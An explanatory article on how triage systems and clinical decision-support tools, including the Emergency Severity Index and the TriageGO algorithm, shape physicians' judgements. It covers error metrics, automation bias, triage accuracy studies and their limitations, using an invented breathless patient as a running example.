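# Clinical triage and decision-support tools that act before the physician's judgement: error, deference and patient safety

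## How tools act before the physician does

Triage sorts patients by urgency and determines who sees a clinician first, where, and what kind of clinician they see. Nurses do it by telephone or at the entrance to emergency departments, where they often give each patient an acuity level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Clinical decision support, a wider category, is software that gives clinicians a score, alert, suggestion or summary about a particular patient. Some of this software applies rules that people wrote, some uses statistical models fitted to past patients' records, and the newest tools run on large language models (LLMs), AI models that read and write text. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) describes tools so embedded in the daily routine that clinicians sometimes cannot opt out of them.

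Many of these tools act before the physician has met the patient, so their mistakes reach a physician who has not yet formed an opinion. When the physician opens the chart, the patient may already have an urgency level, a room and a probable diagnosis. This differs from asking a computer for a second opinion, which a physician does after forming a first.

### A patient with breathlessness

Mrs Doyle, an invented patient, is 67 and has mild heart failure. On a Sunday evening she finds she cannot climb her stairs without stopping. Her left calf aches, and five days ago she came home from a long coach journey. She has an undiagnosed blood clot in her lung.

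A woman types "breathless" into an app and answers its questions about chest pain and fainting, and the app advises her to ring the out-of-hours line. The nurse who answers picks "shortness of breath" from a list and works through the questions on the screen. The software then assigns an urgency level that calls for a clinician to see her within three hours. At the hospital, a triage nurse notes her heart failure and gives her level 3 on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale. A standing protocol for breathless heart patients triggers blood tests and an X-ray. Software that scans her record for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, raises no alert. A chatbot on a tablet takes her history and files a summary headed "worsening heart failure". The physician reads all this before going in to see her, then asks whether she has been taking her water tablets.

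It is a sensible question. Nobody has asked about the coach.

### Five ways of narrowing

The tools used in Mrs Doyle's care narrowed what could happen next in five ways. One was by setting the *order of attention*. Her triage level of 3 put her behind every patient at levels 1 and 2. *The Predictive Role of Lactate in the Emergency Department* describes a department that triages by colour, where breathless patients usually get a colour that requires a doctor to assess them within 60 minutes. Abdelqader and colleagues mention a tool that reorders scans, moving a chest CT up the radiologist's worklist when it detects a possible lung clot. That tool might have helped Mrs Doyle, but nobody ordered a CT for her.

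Tools also set the *place of care*. Dutch out-of-hours services use software like her telephone nurse's, and Spek, Dobbe and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on the accuracy of telephone triage*. The nurse chooses one of 56 "entrance complaints" and answers an average of five questions. The software then assigns one of five levels, from an immediate ambulance to telephone advice, which the nurse or a supervising doctor may overrule. An app can do some of this sorting earlier and with less information. In *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, Bontrup (2026) tested AI models on little more than age, main complaint, risk factors and a few warning signs. With a 5% margin of error, the best model could rule an emergency in or out for about half of users.

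The *framing of the problem* is the label given to the patient's complaint. Mrs Doyle's problem was labelled breathlessness on the telephone and heart failure by the time she reached the physician. Different labels are associated with different treatment. In Spek and colleagues' data for 2019, 77% of callers with a life-threatening illness received a high urgency rating if they rang about chest discomfort, compared with 64% if they rang about shortness of breath. The two groups of patients differ in more than their label, so the label cannot explain all of the difference in urgency.

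The *list of options on offer* consists of the tests and treatments that the physician finds already done or one click away. Having them ready often helps. *Exploring the implementation of nurses' advanced competencies in emergency departments* cites a study in which the medical team judged over 95% of nurse-ordered X-rays adequate, and others in which children with asthma were treated sooner when nurses started steroids themselves. But a heart failure protocol covers tests for heart failure, so Mrs Doyle's list did not include a blood test for clots.

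When sepsis software raises no alert, a busy physician may take that to mean that nothing urgent is going on. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, use the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as evidence of safety, whatever the tool's miss rate. They argue that it is harder to counter than bad advice, because there is no recommendation on the screen to question, and harder to trace, because the record shows only a clinician who missed something. They propose the idea without testing it. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026) provides some evidence for it. Readers went along with the AI in 70% of the cases in which it missed an abnormality, though some of them would presumably have missed it unaided.

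### Measuring how often a tool errs

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive and 50 of them have the illness a tool is meant to detect. The tool scores each patient and flags everyone whose score is above a *threshold*. At the starting threshold, it flags 135 people, 40 of whom are ill. The other two columns show the same tool's results at different thresholds.

| Of 1,000 patients, 50 of them ill | Lower threshold | Starting threshold | Higher threshold |
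|---|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 45 | 40 | 30 |
| Ill and missed | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Not ill but flagged | 190 | 95 | 19 |
| Not ill and not flagged | 760 | 855 | 931 |
| All flagged | 235 | 135 | 49 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| Positive predictive value | 19% | 30% | 61% |

*Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients whom the tool flags (40 of 50), and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag (855 of 950). A physician looking at a flag needs the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged patients who are ill, which here is 40 of 135, or about 30%. It is low because healthy patients outnumber ill ones by nineteen to one, so a 10% error rate among them produces 95 false alarms.

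The same arithmetic makes the absence of a flag look more reassuring than it is. Of the 865 unflagged patients, 98.8% are well, but 95% of all patients were well to begin with. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026) reports that an AI reading chest X-rays had a negative predictive value of 99.7% for collapsed lung, meaning that almost everyone it cleared was in fact clear. A tool that never flagged anything would have had a negative predictive value of nearly 99%, because there were only four collapsed lungs among the 346 X-rays. The AI found three of them.

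Sensitivity and specificity describe a tool at one threshold. The receiver operating characteristic curve covers every threshold by plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate. The area under it, the *AUROC*, is the chance that the tool scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Joining the three settings in the table to each other and to the corners of the graph gives an area of about 0.91. That looks impressive, but at the starting threshold seven in ten flags are false.

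Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, evaluate ADNEX, a real model with the same AUROC as the invented tool. ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It put 578 of 894 women above a threshold of 10%, and 414 of these had cancer, a positive predictive value of 72%. Its specificity was only 64%, far worse than the invented tool's, but its positive predictive value was still high because almost half of the 894 women had cancer.

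ADNEX did less well on *calibration*, the agreement between predicted risks and actual outcomes. In a well-calibrated tool, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% are ill. There were 23% more cancers than ADNEX predicted. The AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on how the tool ranks patients. If every probability were divided by 100, the AUROC would stay the same, but no patient would reach the threshold. Researchers nonetheless check calibration far less often than ranking, according to *Calibration* (2019).

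Lowering the threshold in the table finds five more ill patients but adds 95 false alarms, or nineteen for each extra patient found. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit, which makes the weighting explicit. It is the number of ill patients found minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by its harm relative to the benefit of finding one ill patient. If that weight is one ninth, the starting threshold has the highest net benefit, at 40 − 95/9, or about 29 per 1,000 patients, compared with 24 for the lower threshold and 28 for the higher. If the weight is one thirtieth, the lower threshold has the highest net benefit. Any choice of threshold implies a weight, even if unstated, and the physician who later sees the flag may never learn what it was.

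Triage can be much less accurate in practice than in the table. Among callers whose diagnoses Spek and colleagues could trace, the Dutch telephone nurses and their software together had a sensitivity of 68%, a specificity of 45% and a positive predictive value of 16% for life-threatening illness in 2019.

### Deference, automation bias and anchoring

*Deference* means adopting a tool's output as one's own judgement, whether the output is right or wrong. It is not in itself an error, and it helps the patient when the tool is accurate and the physician cannot answer the question better herself. *Automation bias* means relying on a tool more than its accuracy warrants. It produces errors of commission, when the clinician acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when she misses a problem because the tool did not flag it.

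Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested how correct and incorrect alerts affect prescribing. They had 120 senior medical students prescribe for nine written cases on a simulated system, and each case included one drug that the patient should not have had. Without alerts, the students missed the dangerous drug 49% of the time. Correct alerts cut this to 8%. When the system failed to flag the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead, they missed the dangerous drug 78% of the time and withheld the safe one 64% of the time, compared with 7% without alerts. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and had given them a drug reference for checking. The 78% figure is open to some doubt because the false alarm always came in the same case as the missed danger, so some students may have thought they had found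 the planted error and stopped looking.

These numbers show automation bias, but also why people rely on such systems. If the alerts failed in one case out of ten, students who kept behaving this way would miss about 15% of the dangerous drugs, compared with 49% without a system.

*Anchoring* is staying too close to the first piece of information received. That information can come from a machine or a person, such as an ambulance crew making a guess, and it can influence even a physician who doesn't accept it. Mrs Doyle's physician might distrust the chatbot's summary and think of a clot, but still put the chance of one at 5% when someone who had heard about the calf and the coach first would have said 30%.

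Clinicians also err by ignoring good advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge images of skin lesions before and after seeing AI advice. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was correct, the dermatologists followed the advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). They kept their answer in 86% of the cases where it was right and the advice was wrong.

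Scoring reliance case by case like this can penalize reasonable reliance. A physician who follows a tool that is right in 95 of 100 cases will also follow it in the five where it is wrong, and those five will lower her score even if she had no better policy available. Whether her reliance was reasonable depends on what she could have known at the time: how the tool had done with similar patients, how good her own evidence was, and whether she had time to check.

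### What each kind of study can show

In a *retrospective validation*, researchers run the tool on old records and compare its output with what happened to the patients. If the records come from hospitals or years not used to build the tool, the study also shows whether its accuracy holds up elsewhere. It cannot show what clinicians would have done with the output, because none of them saw it. Calculations meant to fill this gap rest on assumptions. Ashour (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of AI triage in adult emergency departments and found an AUROC of 0.87. The paper also projects 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, along with 45 to 120 extra false alarms, but nobody has observed these changes in patients.

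A *before-and-after comparison* compares a hospital's outcomes before and after it switched the tool on. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine studies of tools in live use. One found that sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments introduced an alert. The analysts adjusted for season and case mix but had no comparison hospital over the same months, so anything else the departments changed could explain the fall.

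In a *natural experiment*, an accident of timing or policy gives the tool to some patients and not to others, for reasons unrelated to their health. A staggered introduction comes close to this. When 19 US hospitals introduced a score for deteriorating patients at different dates, patients who crossed its alert threshold were 16% less likely to die within 30 days at hospitals already using it than at hospitals that had not yet introduced it. The order of introduction could have biased this comparison, because hospitals with better-staffed emergency teams may have gone first.

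A *vignette experiment* uses written cases in place of patients. The researchers know the right answer and can make the tool wrong on purpose, which would be unethical on a ward. This isolates the tool's effect on judgement, but no patient's health is at stake and the experimenters choose how often the tool fails. In one mammogram study, the supposed AI was wrong on 12 of the last 40 images. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review that discusses the study, warns against applying the results directly to practice.

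In a *randomised trial*, chance decides which patients, clinicians or shifts get the tool. Any difference in outcome too large to be luck is then due to the tool and how people used it, in those hospitals and with that version. Taj and colleagues include two large Taiwanese trials of AI that reads electrocardiograms. In one trial of 15,965 patients, 3.6% died within 90 days when physicians received the AI's warnings, compared with 4.3% when they did not. In the other, the AI helped physicians find more patients with weak hearts, but deaths at 30 days did not change. The reviewers rate this second trial at high risk of bias because its investigators changed the main outcome during the trial. Four of the nine studies reported fewer deaths, and only one of those four was randomised.

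### Why accuracy does not establish benefit

A prediction helps a patient only if it reaches someone in time, gives her new information and changes what she does for the better. An accurate tool can fail at any of these points. In one trial in Taj and colleagues' review, physicians given GPT-4, an LLM from 2023, scored 76% on a set of diagnostic cases, against 74% for physicians without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Abdelqader and colleagues note that the model alone scored higher than both groups.

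A tool can also do harm when its predictions are accurate. Suppose a hospital tries to spare dying cancer patients needless radiotherapy by treating only those whom a model predicts will live longest. The model uses tumour growth rate, which predicts survival well because fast growth shortens life. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, as predicted, and the model's AUROC rises. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and proves that a whole class of models can behave this way.

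Their analysis also covers the opposite case, closer to triage, in which a high score usually brings help. If early treatment of flagged patients works, fewer of them deteriorate, so their flags look like false alarms and the tool's measured accuracy falls. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might switch the tool off.

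## The Emergency Severity Index in nurse triage

The Emergency Severity Index, which put Mrs Doyle at level 3, is a sequence of four questions that a nurse answers about each arriving patient. It dates from 1998, and more than 70% of US emergency departments use it, according to *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023). It needs no software. Nurses judge each answer quickly and with little information, so their record with the index is the natural benchmark for any algorithm that recommends a level.

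Most of the evidence concerns version 4. Version 5 came out in 2023, and its error rates may differ, though the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* describes the algorithm as "fundamentally unchanged".

### The four questions

*Just a Minute* (Woodworth and Holmes, 2020) lists the Emergency Severity Index questions in the order a nurse should answer them. If the answer to either of the first two is yes, the process ends there.

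The nurse asks whether the patient needs an immediate life-saving intervention, such as a breathing tube or an emergency drug. A drip or extra oxygen doesn't count. If the answer is yes, the nurse assigns level 1. Mrs Doyle is talking in full sentences and her oxygen saturation is 94%, so the nurse moves on.

The nurse asks, *Is this a patient who should not wait?* A yes gives level 2. One rule of thumb is to imagine a single open bed and ask whether this patient should have it. Severe pain or distress can also justify a yes. A suspected lung clot would be a strong reason, and a nurse who knew about the calf and the coach journey would probably suspect one. This nurse knows only that a woman with heart failure is breathless and looks fairly comfortable, so she answers no.

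*How many resources will this patient need?* The nurse guesses how many kinds of resource the physician will order, not how many individual tests. Five blood tests are one resource, and blood tests plus an X-ray are two. Electrocardiograms, scans and intravenous drugs count, but tablets, crutches and a physical examination don't. A patient expected to need no resources gets level 5, and one expected to need a single resource gets level 4. The nurse expects Mrs Doyle to need blood tests, an X-ray and an electrocardiogram, so the nurse goes on to the last question.

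The nurse checks whether the vital signs are abnormal. In version 4, an adult is in the danger zone with a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92%. Mrs Doyle's pulse is 104, so the nurse must consider moving her up to level 2 but may decide against it. The nurse keeps her at level 3 because a fast pulse is unsurprising in a heart patient who has just walked in from the car park.

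The level then determines the patient's place in the queue. In the large urban department that Woodworth and Holmes studied, patients were seen in order of level, and in order of arrival within each level. A level 4 patient who had just arrived would go ahead of a level 5 patient who had waited all day. During the day, however, patients at levels 4 and 5 could also leave the queue for a separate stream of simpler care, and many other departments run a similar "fast track". A patient on the border between levels 3 and 4 may therefore be seen sooner if assigned the less urgent level.

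Nurses also assign most patients to level 3. In the 21 departments that Sax and colleagues studied, they gave it to 61% of adults. The index does not rank patients within level 3, so Mrs Doyle waits behind everyone at that level who arrived before her.

### Checking 5.3 million levels against what happened next

Sax and colleagues studied all 5,315,176 eligible adult visits from 2016 to 2020 at the Northern California emergency departments of Kaiser Permanente, a health plan that runs its own hospitals. Most earlier studies had judged triage by having experts review visits by hand. This study had far too many visits for that, so five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses agreed on rules that a computer could apply to the records.

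Treatments were sorted into four grades of seriousness. The top grade covers life-saving treatment within an hour of arrival, such as a ventilator or transfer straight to intensive care. It also includes death in the department. The second covers the same events later in the stay, along with certain emergency drugs and some other urgent treatments. In the table, the top grade is labelled "life-saving" and the top two together are labelled "critical".

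| Level the nurse gave | Undertriage if the patient had | Overtriage if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | Fewer than two resources and no critical treatment |
| 2 | Life-saving treatment | Fewer than two resources |
| 3 | Critical treatment | Fewer than two resources |
| 4 | More than one resource, admission to hospital, or treatment of any of the four grades | No resources |
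| 5 | Any resource, admission to hospital, or treatment of any of the four grades | (not possible) |

By these rules, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of patients and overtriaged 28.9%. Few patients need critical treatment, so the undertriage rate can be low even when nurses miss many of those who do. Nurses had put only 65.9% of the patients who needed it at level 1 or 2. The rest included stroke patients at level 4 who needed clot-dissolving drugs, and patients at level 3 who were in septic shock. Specificity was 83.4%. Combined with the 65.9% sensitivity and the number of patients at levels 1 and 2, this implies that roughly one in nine patients at those levels went on to have critical treatment. That is not strong evidence of poor triage, because level 2 is for patients who might be in danger, and most people with worrying chest pain are not having a heart attack.

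Many of the errors were also minor. A level 4 patient who has a blood test and an X-ray counts as undertriaged, though the patient was probably not in danger. The researchers therefore identified "meaningful" errors, chiefly patients at level 3 or 4 who needed critical treatment and patients at level 2 or 3 who used no resources. These made up 1.1% and 7.0% of all visits, respectively.

About a fifth of the meaningful undertriage involved patients given one drug, a concentrated sugar solution for dangerously low blood glucose. More than half of these patients were taking insulin or another drug that lowers glucose. Some may have been reasonably well on arrival, and their glucose may have dropped while they waited without food, in which case the triage level was right when the nurse assigned it. The finding is still useful because a department can check the glucose of waiting patients with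 diabetes without changing how it triages.

Nurses triaged children much less accurately, by a similar measure. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) covers about a million visits to the same 21 departments over the same years. Nurses triaged 34.1% of the children correctly, overtriaged 58.5% and undertriaged 7.4%.

Other triage scales may do no better. *Comment on van wegen et al* (Mirhaghi, 2025) discusses a comparison of three scales in which the proportion of patients in the least urgent category who died in hospital was 0.8% for the Emergency Severity Index, 6.3% for the Manchester Triage System and 12.4% for the Netherlands Triage Standard. The comparison was observational, so differences between the patients could account for some of that gap.

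### Resources are not urgency

Whether nurses are wrong about two children in three depends on what counts as wrong. The rules compare the triage level a nurse assigned with what clinicians later did, which is an imperfect guide to how urgently the patient needed to be seen.

*Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* explains that the handbook recommends level 2 for children who are a danger to themselves or others. If a teenager who has threatened to kill himself spends the afternoon talking to a psychiatrist and has no tests, he has used no countable resources. A resource-based rule would count him as overtriaged, even though the nurse followed the handbook. A milder version of the problem arises when a nurse expects a feverish toddler to need blood tests, but the physician examines the child and prescribes a syrup, and the visit is recorded as an error.

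The count also depends on the physician. Sax and colleagues cite research in which emergency physicians differed twofold in how much they ordered and how often they admitted patients. A nurse could give two identical patients the same level and be right about only one, because their physicians ordered different amounts. Physicians may also order more tests because the nurse chose level 3, and those tests would then make the level look correct.

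The true rate of undertriage could be higher than 3.3%, because the rules count only events during the stay in the department and exclude later harm from a missed diagnosis. Suppose Mrs Doyle's physician accepts the heart failure label, adjusts her water tablets and sends her home. She has used three resources and had no critical treatment, so her triage counts as correct under the rules. It would still count as correct if she died at home on Tuesday.

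The researchers tested their rules by having pairs of clinicians review 200 records without seeing the computer's classifications. The clinicians agreed with the computer 96% of the time, but they were the same eight people who had written the rules, so the result is better evidence that the computer applied the rules faithfully than that the rules are right. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, covered 5,929 patients with one of three emergencies. Two physicians checked a sample of 50 and agreed with over 95% of the "undertriaged" and "correct" labels but with fewer than half of the "overtriaged" ones. Many of the patients labelled "overtriaged" had gone through the department so fast that they had no critical treatment there. Some were heart attack patients whom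 ambulance crews had already diagnosed, and level 1 was correct for them.

That sample is too small and unusual to correct the 28.9% figure, but it suggests treating the overtriage rates for both adults and children as measures of how badly nurses predict resource use. The undertriage figures are more reliable, since few people would dispute that a patient who needed a ventilator was urgent.

### An eight-minute delay, on average

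The team's follow-up found much shorter delays than one would expect if a third of critically ill patients get too low a level. In *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same five years of visits and compared patients with similar needs who had received different levels. Undertriaged high-acuity patients had an 8-minute delay in care compared with high-acuity patients at the right level. Overtriaged low-acuity patients had a 3-minute delay and spent 42 minutes longer in the department than low-acuity patients triaged correctly.

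An average delay of eight minutes could mean that nine patients in ten lost no time and the tenth waited an extra 80 minutes. A patient given a low priority loses no time when every bed is free, but a great deal when thirty people are in the waiting room.

The patient's condition also matters, as the 2025 study shows for its three emergencies. In aortic dissection, the wall of the body's main artery tears. Undertriaged patients waited 46 minutes for a physician to order a chest scan, compared with 37 minutes for correctly triaged patients. They also waited 18 minutes longer for a drug that reduces strain on the artery, and stayed in the department 64 minutes longer before going on to definitive treatment. Earlier research cited in the paper puts the death rate for tears near the heart at 0.5% to 2% for each hour after symptoms begin. If the extra hour delayed surgery, it could have killed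 up to two in every hundred patients with tears near the heart.

Among patients with bleeding around the brain, undertriage was associated with a delay of only 2.4 minutes in ordering a head scan, but 33 minutes in ordering drugs to lower blood pressure. Doctors disagree about how much those drugs help.

For major heart attacks, the triage level made almost no difference. Nurses had put 16% of these patients at level 3, but the typical patient had an electrocardiogram ordered within five minutes, whether undertriaged or not. All 21 departments had a standing protocol that let the triage nurse start the test without waiting for a physician. Because heart attacks are common and well protected against triage error, an average over all critically ill patients will look better than the results for patients with rarer conditions. The heart attack result also suggests that a department can sometimes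 make a triage error harmless more easily than it can prevent one.

An average of this kind omits the delay that overtriage causes for other patients. If an overtriaged patient occupies a bed for an extra 42 minutes, someone else has to wait for it, and that wait appears in the other patient's record, if it appears anywhere.

None of these comparisons proves that the triage level caused the delay. Fewer than half of the dissection patients came in with chest pain. A tear that feels like backache will mislead the physician as well as the triage nurse, so the physician might have been just as slow to order the scan if the patient had been assigned level 2. The researchers adjusted for chest pain and vital signs, but they could not account for everything that makes a patient look well. Separating the effect of the level from the effect of the illness requires a natural experiment.

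### Strict nurses and lenient nurses

Patients are matched with triage nurses largely by chance, and the nurse can affect the ESI level a patient receives. Rates of undertriage differed threefold among Kaiser's 21 emergency departments, and nurses within the same department also differ. Several economists have made use of these differences.

Chan and Gruber (2020), in *Provider Discretion and Variation in Resource Allocation*, examined triage in 108 emergency departments, treating which department a patient went to as nearly random. They found a "striking rate" of inversions, in which a sicker patient waits longer than a healthier one. They judged who was sicker both by what happened to the patients afterwards and by the information available beforehand. Inversions by the first measure may be bad luck, but those by the second are harder to excuse because the signs were there when the patient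 arrived. In an earlier conference paper, *Triage Judgments in the Emergency Department* (2019), they argued from the variation in triage that an algorithm imitating the average nurse will inherit that nurse's mistakes, so designers should have it imitate good decisions instead.

Woodworth and Holmes compared individual triage nurses in a department with two entrances, one for ambulances and one for everybody else. Each entrance had its own triage nurse, but all patients joined the same queue. The study judged how strict each nurse was by the levels they gave to sprained ankles, which are easy to recognise and much alike. Nurses who typically gave a sprained ankle level 4 or 5 counted as strict, and those who typically gave a more urgent level counted as lenient. Both groups saw patients of similar ages with similar diagnoses. Seeing a strict nurse added about nine minutes to the wait for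 patients around the border of levels 2 and 3, and about four minutes for those around the border of levels 1 and 2.

They then asked whether the extra waiting made patients more expensive to treat, on the theory that people who deteriorate need more care. Across 187,149 visits, they estimated that an additional hour of waiting raised the hospital's costs by 30% near the border between levels 1 and 2 and by 21% near the border between levels 2 and 3. They found no clear effect near the border between levels 3 and 4.

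The finding about waits is more convincing than the one about costs. The researchers estimated costs separately for each triage level, but a patient's level depended partly on how strict the nurse was. Strict nurses send borderline patients down to level 3, so the patients they leave at levels 1 and 2 are sicker on average than those of lenient nurses and would cost more even if waits were the same. Controlling for age, sex and diagnosis reduces this problem but does not remove it. The cost figures also extrapolate from differences of four to nine minutes to an effect per hour.

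The method also assumes, as Woodworth and Holmes state explicitly, that the triage level stops affecting care once the physician sees the patient. But a physician who reads "level 4" on the chart may expect a minor problem and look less hard for a serious one. A strict nurse would then affect her patients' care through both the label and the wait, and this experiment cannot separate the two effects.

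Suzuki (2024), in *Essays in Microeconomics*, applied the same idea to a telephone advice line, where some nurses send more callers to the emergency department than others do. Among callers whose destination depended on which nurse picked up, going to the emergency department raised the chance of hospital admission within three days by 5.3 percentage points and the chance of another emergency visit within the month by 3.7 points. Short-term mortality didn't differ. Suzuki concludes that diverting such callers to less intensive care is probably justified. That is reasonable for borderline callers, although deaths within days of a call are so rare that a study could miss a small difference, and the result doesn't apply to callers who are obviously ill.

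### Differences by race and ethnicity

Triage depends heavily on the nurse's discretion, and error rates differ by patients' race. In the Kaiser data on adults, nurses undertriaged 4.0% of Black patients and 3.1% of White patients. After adjustment for age, vital signs, other illnesses, the hospital and other factors, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage and a 4.6% higher relative risk of overtriage. The gap was widest between Black men and White women, at 41% for undertriage. Undertriage was also more common among Asian, Black and Hispanic children than among White children.

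Other researchers have compared the assigned levels directly, without judging whether they were correct. *Non-White Patients Assigned Less Severe Triage Scores* (Solomon, 2023) reports on a study of 249,829 visits to seven departments for five common complaints. For chest pain, the average level was 2.55 for White patients and 2.68 for Hispanic patients, where a higher number means less urgent. A difference of this size would result if nurses had rated about one in eight Hispanic patients one level less urgent than White patients with the same complaint.

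Neither kind of study settles whether nurses treat identical patients differently. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) objects to the observational research because people who have no regular doctor may go to an emergency department with milder chest pain, and a less urgent level would then be correct. Kaiser's method partly avoids this problem by checking each level against later care. But if physicians order fewer tests for Black patients than for equally ill White patients, some correctly triaged Black patients will look overtriaged and some undertriaged ones will look correctly triaged, which would make the measured gap in undertriage too small. Standardised cases avoid both problems because every nurse judges the same symptoms and only the patient's race or ethnicity changes.

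## TriageGO, an algorithm that advises the triage nurse

TriageGO is software that recommends an Emergency Severity Index level to the triage nurse, who then chooses the level. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed it, and Radiometer, a medical device company owned by the Danaher Corporation, sells it. A patient's level depends partly on which nurse assigns it, so a consistent second opinion could plausibly help. Most of the evidence that TriageGO helps comes from three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven health system.

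### Three predictions and a level

Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe how the tool works. It uses information that a triage nurse collects anyway: age, sex, how the patient arrived, the main complaint, pulse, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and blood pressure. It also uses the patient's current medical problems. From these it estimates three probabilities:

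- *critical care*, meaning admission to intensive care or death in hospital
- *emergency surgery*, meaning an operation within 12 hours of the decision about where the patient goes next
- *admission* to hospital for any reason

Each hospital has its own version of TriageGO, fitted to records of its own past patients. The model is a random forest, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a press article about the Yale study. A random forest fits many decision trees to random samples of past records and combines their predictions.

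If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery passes a threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it uses the probability of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. The recommendation appears within seconds, with a written reason. To produce the reason, the software uses a method called Shapley values, which divides the difference between this patient's risk and the average patient's among the inputs. Suppose the average risk of critical care is 3% and Mrs Doyle's is 9%. Her heart failure might account for 2.5 of the six extra percentage points, her oxygen saturation for 2, her age for 1 and her pulse for 0.5. The software turns this into a sentence, which would mention her heart failure but not the coach journey, because nobody entered it.

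The nurse records whether she agrees and assigns whatever level she thinks right.

TriageGO drops the index's question about resources and predicts admission instead, so it doesn't depend on how many blood tests a physician tends to order. But a patient's outcome is still an imperfect guide to urgency. Someone with a severe allergic reaction needs adrenaline within minutes and may be home by evening. If nurses have always treated such patients quickly, few of these patients will have reached intensive care, and a model trained on their records could rate the next one as low risk. A nurse asking the index's first two questions would not make that mistake, which is a good reason to let her overrule the software.

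### Before and after in three departments

Taylor, Chmura and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, compared 174,648 visits in the 180 days before and after each department started using the tool. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?*, once nurses had the tool, they recognised a larger share of the patients who turned out to need critical care, and patients reached a care area sooner.

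The table converts the number of patients at each level to a rate per 1,000 visits. The last two rows are illustrations, not results. They assume that 25 patients in every 1,000 need critical care, that nurses recognise 80% of them before and 84% after, and that the hospital admits 3% of the patients at levels 4 and 5 in both periods.

| Per 1,000 visits | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or 2 | 273 | 249 |
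| Level 3 | 488 | 397 |
| Level 4 or 5 | 239 | 354 |
| Critical care patients recognised (of 25, illustrative) | 20 | 21 |
| Admitted after being given level 4 or 5 (illustrative) | 7 | 11 |

On these assumptions, nurses would recognise one more critically ill patient per 1,000 visits, or about 90 across the three departments in half a year. In practice, the nurses also assigned a smaller share of patients to level 1 or 2. A department can find more critically ill patients by ranking more people as urgent, so finding more while ranking fewer as urgent suggests better sorting.

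The change was much larger at the other end of the scale, where 115 more patients per 1,000 received level 4 or 5. If the hospital admitted the same percentage of this larger group as before, the number of patients per 1,000 who were ranked low and then needed a hospital bed would have risen by 48%, whatever that percentage was. Some of them might have benefited, if the fast track was quicker than the queue at level 3. Others would have spent time in an area set up for minor injuries such as sprains. The study cannot show how either group fared because it did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, as *What if AI ran ER triage?* notes.

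### Winter before, summer after

The departments switched the tool on at different times, the first in May 2021 and the last in April 2023. In those two departments, the "before" period ran through the winter and the "after" period through the summer. The first department's winter was the pandemic winter of 2020–21. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that seasonal trends could have affected their results.

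The number of visits also rose, by 7,840, while the number of patients at levels 1 and 2 barely changed (22,769 before and 22,721 after). Many people with minor complaints avoided hospitals during the pandemic and later came back. If all the extra visits were of this kind, and nurses had kept triaging as before, the share at levels 4 and 5 would still have risen from 23.9% to 30.4%. That would explain more than half of the increase without any effect from the software, though the assumption is extreme.

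The season might explain the better recognition of critical illness, but an influx of mild cases cannot, because that measure counts only patients who needed critical care. Intensive care units fill up in winter, and the illnesses that bring people to them change, so the patients who counted as critical in summer may have been easier to spot. The same doubt applies to the most dramatic result in *What if AI ran ER triage?*, that high-acuity patients reached critical care more than two hours sooner. Either earlier recognition or more free intensive care beds could have caused this.

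### Nurses who agreed with the tool

Taylor and colleagues also divided the nurses by how often they agreed with the recommendations. Those who agreed often generally did better than the tool would have done alone, and those who agreed less often did worse than the tool on every measure. The researchers take this as a sign that human judgement and AI may work well together, but concede that the nurses who agreed more may simply have been better nurses.

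The second explanation can produce the whole pattern on its own. In a simple example, triage is a choice between urgent and not urgent, and the tool is right 80% of the time. Two nurses never look at the tool's advice. One is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are independent of the tool's. The better nurse will agree with the tool in 74% of cases and the weaker one in 56%. An analyst would find that the nurse who agreed with the tool more often was more accurate than it, and that the other nurse was less accurate, although the tool had influenced neither.

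Differences between shifts could have a similar effect. A nurse who sees mostly obvious cases will often agree with the software and often be right.

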